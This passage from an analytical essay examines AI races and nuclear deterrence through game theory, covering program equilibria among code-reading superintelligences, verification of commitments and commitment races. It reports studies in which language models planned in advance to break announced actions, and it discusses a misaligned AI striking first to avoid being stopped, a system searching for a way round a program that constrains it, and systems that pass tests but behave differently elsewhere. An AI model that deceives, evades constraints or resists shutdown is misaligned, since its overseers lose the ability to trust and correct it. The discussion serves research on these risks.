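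For a large enough C, the game is the stag hunt again, with one equilibrium in which both states pause and another in which both race. Roussel and colleagues also find cases in which a state with a big lead should pause even if its rival races, because the leader will probably still win. Tan responds to work of this kind by arguing that the race has already begun, so a rival's acceleration is normal. He assumes this empirical claim in his model without testing it.

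### Is there a second strike in an AI race?

Tan also claims that the loser of an AI race has no credible second strike. If the winner's system works, the winner dominates the loser completely. If it fails, everyone is ruined, including those who waited. Either way, the loser cannot punish the winner for going first.

A surviving nuclear force would change this. Suppose the loser has a 30 per cent chance of retaliating against a winner that tries to dominate it, with damage of 100. Only the winner suffers this damage, so it does not cancel out, and in the example above it raises the winner's threshold from 1.1 to 31. Fearon, in a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to make methods of defeating nuclear deterrents work, and that countermeasures could protect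 against them. Delaney also thinks an early superintelligence might leave dozens of warheads able to retaliate. If they are right, the loser of the race could still launch a second strike, at least for a time.

A threat of nuclear war is credible only as a response to something very serious. A state might well launch its missiles to stop a conquest or an attempt to disarm it, but it is much less likely to do so because a foreign company has switched on a better AI system. Nuclear forces are therefore better at deterring the winner of an AI race from using superintelligence to conquer others than at deterring anyone from building it. A government that expects its deterrent to fail later still has a motive to strike preventively.

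Hidden copies of weights are a poorer substitute. A surviving system might attack the winner's computer networks, but it would need chips and access, and its opponent would be a more capable system that expected the attack. Copies could also let the loser continue its project and keep some share of the benefits. In Tan's model, guaranteeing the loser a share is one way to close the suicide region, but with the figures used here that share would have to be about 48 per cent. An older system running on the remaining chips would be unlikely to bring in that much.

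Copies are better at discouraging an attack. If they reduce a saboteur's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.5, the prize needed to justify an attack rises from 11 to 100 under Tan's nuclear formula, applied to sabotage. Copies protect a system as dispersal protects bombers, and they give a rival no new reason to fear a sudden attack. But a system with copies in many secret places is also harder for its owner to shut down.

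Better monitoring has mixed effects too. Tan expects reliable inspections to calm the race early on, because a state that knows its rival is years away can take its time over safety. Near the end, a lagging state would learn from the same inspections that it was about to lose, and might deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. It might instead attack, although Tan's model does not include that choice.

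### The view in October 2026

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, weigh the dangers of war, of being overtaken and of losing control of AI. They give several reasons to doubt that anyone will launch a preventive war. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and tend to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to end a rival's programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless.

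They do not think this settles the matter. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Taiwan makes this more likely because it supplies a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already disputed. A state might also enter a crisis unaware that cyberattacks had compromised its forces, so both sides would expect to win.

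The motive may be weaker now than much American debate suggests. Rendall and colleagues find little sign, at least in public, that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. American policy is inconsistent too, since a government determined to win would hardly have let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. But Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could start one, because China may feel it has to compete if it becomes convinced that the United States is racing.

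They also describe reciprocal fear between people and an AI system. People could stop a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with theirs, only before it became superintelligent, and the system might foresee that they would try. Each side might then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate.

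## What superior reasoning and binding commitments would change

Suppose two rival states each put a superintelligence in charge of its nuclear forces. Both systems understand the problem at least as well as Schelling did, and each knows this about the other. Whether this makes the states safer depends on which numbers in Schelling's models can be changed by better reasoning.

### What better reasoning does to the numbers

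One of these numbers is P, the chance that a side attacks when it should not. A superintelligence should make irrational and mistaken attacks rarer, although its own government's officers or faulty wiring could still cause an attack it did not choose. Better reasoning would not remove a real preference for war, because a system can reason perfectly and still want something that only a successful war would bring. Its rival may be unable to rule this out.

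Suppose, though, that P is zero on both sides and that both know it. On Schelling's scale, peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack is worth h, and a war that both sides start at once is worth 0. Both sides can hold back if P is below 1 − h, so when P is zero, peace is an equilibrium for every h below 1. If h is above 1, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so setting P to zero makes no difference.

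| Value of h | Chance of irrational attack that each side can tolerate | Outcome if that chance is 6 per cent on both sides | Outcome if it is zero on both sides |
|:---:|:---:|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 50 per cent | Both can hold back | Both can hold back |
| 0.95 | Below 5 per cent | Both attack | Both can hold back |
| 1.05 | None | Both attack | Both attack |

Better reasoning helps most when h is 0.95. Even then, mutual attack remains a second equilibrium, and each side must be more than 95 per cent sure that the other intends to hold back.

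A superintelligence could raise or lower h. In the earlier example, a country that strikes first loses 20 million lives, so h rises above 1 only if its government values victory more than those lives. If a superintelligence found a plan of attack that would lose only 2 million lives, the government would need to value victory only a tenth as much. A superintelligence could also help hide submarines and protect command links, which would increase the attacker's losses under every plan. Pimpale and Winter-Levy disagree about whether attackers or defenders would gain more, which depends on physics and engineering.

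Better sensors would lower Q, the chance that an attack achieves surprise, and better deception would raise it. With P at zero, both sides can hold back if Qh is below 1. If h is 1.5, for example, surprise must work less than two thirds of the time. A superintelligence might also be more willing than a general to accept Schelling's argument that a side can gain by visibly weakening its own ability to launch a surprise attack.

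The loop of false alarms would add less to the risk of attack, for two reasons. Better analysis would help each side tell real attacks from noise, and a lower P would give each side less reason to act on a doubtful alarm. In the earlier example, the loop raised a 2 per cent chance of attack for other reasons to about 9 per cent. It would raise a 0.1 per cent chance only to about 0.11 per cent, and a zero chance would stay at zero. Part of this gain would be lost if both sides acted at machine speed on their first reading.

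Private doubts are harder to remove by reasoning. When h is between 0.5 and 1, peace depends on common knowledge of h. Two superintelligences that had each privately worked out h almost exactly would still lack that common knowledge.

The remaining factor is the power to make binding commitments, which the states in Fearon's account lacked. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests remedies such as escrow payments and legal contracts, but those need an outside authority. However, a rival could in principle read the code and weights that produce an AI system's decisions, which it cannot do with a president's mind.

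### The case that the danger carries over

Someone who thinks superintelligent rivals would face the same instability can point to the bottom row of the table, where neither side misunderstands anything. Each attacks because of what its weapons can do and what it wants, as in the case Fearon describes, in which the first-strike advantage leaves no settlement that both sides would keep.

Better reasoning could even remove a safeguard. Human leaders doubt their own war plans, which makes them more cautious. In the earlier example, a one in four chance that a first strike would go badly raised the critical probability from 0.2 to about 0.38. If a superintelligence corrected the plan's flaws and cut that chance to one in 20, the critical probability would drop to about 0.24. It might instead discover that the true chance of failure was one in two, which would raise the critical probability to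 0.55. Accurate knowledge makes an attack more tempting if the opposing force is vulnerable, and confirms that an attack would be a disaster if the force is secure.

This position is right about Schelling's original game, in which each side can only attack or hold back and neither can see how the other will decide. It is weaker if superintelligence adds options, since Powell's work on crises showed how much difference one extra option, backing down, can make.

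### Two programs that read each other's code

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

Suppose h is 1.5, so that ordinary players both attack and get 0. Each side now submits a program that holds back only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Both hold back and get 1. If one side instead submits a program that attacks, hoping to get 1.5, the codes no longer match, so the other program attacks too and both sides get 0.

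This arrangement breaks easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant change to one program, such as an added comment, would make the two defect against each other. Rival militaries are very unlikely to write identical code. Each program could instead simulate the other to predict what it will do, but the simulated program would then simulate the first, and neither would finish.

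*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that instead looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will hold back against it. If FairBot finds a proof, it holds back. Otherwise, it attacks. If states A and B each write their own FairBot, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. A's program holds back if there is a proof that B's will, and B's holds back if there is a proof that A's will.
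2. If there were a proof that both hold back, each program would find the proof it needs, and both would in fact hold back.
3. Step 2 follows from the two programs' code, so a formal system that can describe the code can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement.
5. There is therefore a proof that both programs hold back. Each finds it, and both hold back.

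Löb's theorem rules out mutual attack. Before step 4, that outcome looks as consistent as mutual restraint, since two programs that found no proof would both attack. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot also never holds back against a program that attacks, because the system contains no proof that an attacker will hold back. Barasz and colleagues add that the two programs can be written in different programming languages and, within limits, can even use different formal systems.

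A real program can't search for ever, so in 2022 Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell studied a version that checks only proofs up to a fixed length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that two copies cooperate if the limit is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues then used a computer proof checker to work out how such programs fare against others. The table gives some of their results in Schelling's payoffs, with h at 1.5 and a large limit on proof length. Each number is the payoff to the program named on the left.

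| Program | Against one that always holds back | Against one that always attacks | Against FairBot | Against the mirror image |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Always holds back | 1 | −1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Always attacks | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot: attacks unless it proves that the other will hold back | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Mirror image: holds back unless it proves that the other will attack | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |

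Two copies of the mirror image attack each other, because the same circular reasoning now leads to a proof that both attack. This happens even though the design sounds more peaceful than FairBot, since it gives its rival the benefit of the doubt. When the mirror image faces FairBot, it holds back and FairBot attacks it, a result that settled an open question in the field. Two governments that both wanted peace could therefore choose the wrong rule and end up at war, so the benefit of proof-based commitment depends on details that are easy to get wrong.

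Barasz and colleagues preferred a harsher program, PrudentBot. It holds back against FairBot and against itself, but it attacks a program that always holds back, because attacking yields 1.5 instead of 1. They defended this by comparing such a program to a cold virus, which nobody feels obliged to repay for not mutating into something worse. A nuclear state following this rule would destroy a country because it had made itself harmless. A state that expects to face such an opponent should therefore make its restraint conditional on the opponent's.

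Reading each other's code does not guarantee that the two sides will cooperate. With a library of eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues found equilibria with full cooperation, equilibria with none, and one with cooperation in 11 of every 18 encounters. A program that worked like FairBot was the only one that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium. When they let the more successful programs spread through a population, every simulated population ended up cooperating fully. With ten programs in the library, 97.5 per cent did. But populations learn through repeated encounters, and two nuclear states might not survive the first one that goes badly.

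### What AI systems do with each other's programs

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament, held well before language models could write code, in which each program received its opponent's source code. Analysing the code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

Language models can at least read such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave a range of models 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the programs' names gave no clue, and 84 per cent when the researchers also scrambled the other names in the code. Programs that acted partly at random were harder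 to predict.

If 12 per cent of verdicts that a rival was peaceful were wrong, a side would be right to rely on such a verdict only if h was below 0.88. The best models of 2026 would probably make fewer errors. But the 239 programs came from a public research library, and a hostile state would write its program to mislead the reader.

In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other and could revise them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous version. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents. But when evolution was simulated, both honest and deceptive populations could persist in the prisoner's dilemma, while the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over in a coin-collecting game. The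 programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and relied more on experience later. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that they assumed perfect transparency and did not use formal verification, so the experiment leaves out the problems that would worry a nuclear rival most.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) takes a similar approach, using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs. This avoids the long search for proofs but loses FairBot's guarantee that it will never hold back against an attacker.

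An announcement does not by itself bind the agent that makes it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put three leading models into six repeated games in which each agent made a private plan, announced an action and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, agents had privately planned more than 90 per cent of their broken announcements in advance. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. Some models also treated announcements as binding while others did not, and the resulting gap in payoffs lasted for all ten rounds. A system's record of keeping its word in trade talks would therefore be poor evidence of what it would do in a nuclear crisis.

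### Would similar minds need to read code?

Two superintelligences might be able to cooperate just because they think alike. Barasz and colleagues quote an old version of this argument, in which two rational players in the same situation are like two good students working out the same sum, who will reach the same answer. B will therefore do whatever A does. Each gets 0 if both attack and 1 if both hold back, so A should hold back. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

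The resemblance does not have to be perfect. Suppose h is 1.5 and B makes the same choice as A with a known probability, but otherwise attacks regardless of A's choice. By this reasoning, A should hold back if that probability is above 60 per cent. If B instead does the opposite of A in the remaining cases, the threshold is 75 per cent.

Causal decision theorists reject the calculation because they think an agent should count only the effects its action causes. A's choice does not cause B's, so they say A should treat B's choice as fixed and attack. Attacking gives A 1.5 instead of 1 if B holds back, and 0 instead of −1.5 if B attacks. They consider it irrelevant that A's restraint would be good evidence of B's restraint.

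Evidential decision theorists reply that a choice can be worth making because of what it is evidence for. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory, which treats a decision as the output of a procedure. If A and B run the same procedure, its output determines both choices. If they are exact copies in identical situations, one cannot attack while the other holds back. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, and a superintelligence's design or training might lead it to take either side.

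A's choice of program causally affects what B's program does, because B's program reads A's program. A causal decision theorist can therefore submit FairBot without accepting any claim about similar minds.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar they were to their opponent in a single prisoner's dilemma, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. They collected ten answers for each decision. Six models always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100, becoming fully cooperative somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70 per cent of answers when similarity was 80 per cent, but it never cooperated at 100. Many of the written explanations mentioned the model's own payoff, so the models seem to have cooperated largely because they expected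 to benefit.

The models cooperated about as much whichever kind of test produced the similarity score. Two of them, made by Google and Anthropic, even responded to scores that were random noise. A rival could exploit a system that trusts such a score by appearing similar and then attacking. This argument also fits real rivals poorly, because separate and hostile teams would build their systems for different purposes. The two systems' calculations would also differ if A's missiles were vulnerable and B's were not.

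### Is this the program that controls the weapons?

Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results meant that intelligent, rational agents would cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. They answered, "In a word, no, not yet." They thought the most artificial part of their setting was the perfectly reliable exchange of source code.

For nuclear rivals, the proposal to make binding commitments through inspectable programs is weakest on verification. Inspectors could check whether the digital fingerprint of the program they had read matched that of the program at a missile base. A match would show that the files were the same at that moment, but not that the machine ran the file faithfully or that the missiles had no other launch switch. An engineer could also load a different program after the inspection.

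Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this worry. If each side can change what its program does without changing what the other side sees, the program game has the same pure equilibrium outcomes as the original game. When h is above 1, that means mutual attack. Testing a system instead of reading it leaves the same problem, because the system can behave well on the tests and differently on other inputs.

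Inspection does not have to be perfect, however. Suppose that a side secretly switches to an attacking program and that its rival notices in time with probability d. If the rival notices, it attacks too and both get 0. Cheating has an expected value of (1 − d) × h, and honesty is worth 1, so cheating does not pay if

d > 1 − 1/h.

A one in three chance of detection is enough when h is 1.5, but the chance must be two in three when h is 3 and nine in ten when h is 10. Inspection has the same effect as a lower Q in Schelling's game, since both make a successful surprise less likely. But detection must come in time, which is a strict requirement when a missile takes half an hour to arrive and somebody can change a program in seconds.

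Duclaux and colleagues also tested the same eight programs with only partial knowledge of their opponents. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. When programs cooperated only if they were at least 80 per cent sure that their partner was suitable, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that cooperated only when certain needed complete transparency. If real inspections worked like this, years of gradual improvement could achieve nothing until they crossed a threshold. But identifying one of eight known programs is much easier than identifying one from everything a foreign military might write.

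Hidden weapons are a separate problem, because A could read all the code that controls B's missiles and still not learn of a submarine that the code does not control. If A thinks there is some chance that B has a secret force with orders to attack, that chance takes the place of P in Schelling's first game. When h is close to 1, even a small chance can give A a reason to strike first.

The strictest inspection is therefore needed when h is high, yet inspection could raise h. To show A that it has no secret submarine, B would have to let A search the places where its declared submarines hide. Suppose that h is 0.2 and each side has a 10 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, which both can easily tolerate. If they open everything to each other, they reduce that chance to zero, but each also learns where the other's weapons are, and h rises to 1.2. Peace then depends entirely on programs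 that each side must keep checking, instead of on submarines that nobody could find.

B can avoid some of this exposure. Cryptographers can prove certain facts about data without revealing the data, so B might prove that its program follows an agreed rule while keeping its submarines' positions secret. But such a proof covers only the data that B supplies, and B could leave out a submarine. Knowing the rule could also help A. If A knows how much evidence B's program needs before it responds, A can design an attack that stays just below that level.

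It would also be very hard to prove anything useful about a whole superintelligence, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no programmer wrote. Duclaux and colleagues say the gap between their small programs and large neural networks is a main obstacle. The two states might do better to put a short, simple program between each superintelligence and its missiles and prove facts about that program. The superintelligence would then have a reason to look for a way round the program, and its rival would have to judge whether it had found one.

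Schelling's older suggestion avoids many of these problems. A state that gives up accurate warheads or pays for its rival's radar changes h or Q in a way the rival can see without reading any code. Superintelligences may find more measures of this kind than people have, and programs could then deal with the remaining danger.

### Racing to commit first

Binding commitments can also create conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make them "dual-use" because they can help actors who do not trust each other to cooperate, but they also make extortion and brinkmanship possible and can leave actors no way out when the stakes are high.

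Programs that read each other can support many bargains. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure alone can be an equilibrium. If peace is worth 2 in total and war is worth 0 to each side, the equilibria include both an equal split and a split of 1.9 to 0.1. The uneven split can be an equilibrium when one program refrains from attacking only if its rival accepts 0.1, and the rival accepts. Barasz and colleagues acknowledged that programs like FairBot turn other games into bargaining problems without showing how to solve them.

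In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) described how binding commitments could lead to disaster. He considered agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about, even if a rival's past malice produced them. Such an agent gives in to a binding threat because giving in is the best choice left. Its rival therefore gains by making a binding threat first, and the agent gains by doing the same to its rival, so both want to commit as early as possible. Commitments made in haste may be incompatible.

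An invented example shows why each side would take the risk. Two states claim the same island. If one binds itself to fight for it before the other does, it gains 10, and the other gives way and loses 10. If neither commits, they share the island and each gets 0. If both hurry to commit, each is equally likely to be first, but there is a 5 per cent chance that they commit too close together to see each other's commitment. They then fight, and each loses 100.

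If both states hurry to commit themselves, each expects to lose 5. If only one hurries, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. The race to commit is therefore another prisoner's dilemma, like the one over weapons, because each state does better by hurrying whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither hurried.

Superior reasoning might start the race to commit earlier. A system that can predict its rival's commitments may have an incentive to bind itself before it considers the rival, because predicting that the rival will stand firm would give it a reason to give way. It would then be deliberately committing itself with poor information.

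There may be ways to avoid a race to commit first. If an agent never gives in to threats made to exploit it, and its rival knows this in time, the rival has no reason to make such threats. But the agent must take into account how a threat came about, and it must go to war if someone tests it. The two states could also agree that no commitment binds until several days after it is announced, so that each can withdraw its own if the commitments conflict. The race might then move to the end of the waiting period, with each state hoping the other will withdraw.

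It is unclear whether a superintelligence would find a complete solution to commitment races. The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an agent could resist a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until after making its own commitment. An April 2025 update said this argument had a potentially fatal flaw. It kept the more modest claim that, if both sides used the method, it might stop a small overlap between their demands from growing into a disaster.

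How secure the two forces are also affects this race. In the island example, a state facing a rival that hurries loses 10 by giving way and 100 in a war, so it gains by hurrying as long as the chance of a clash is below 10 per cent. If it could destroy most of its rival's weapons, and so lose only 20 in a war, it would gain by hurrying at any chance below 50 per cent.
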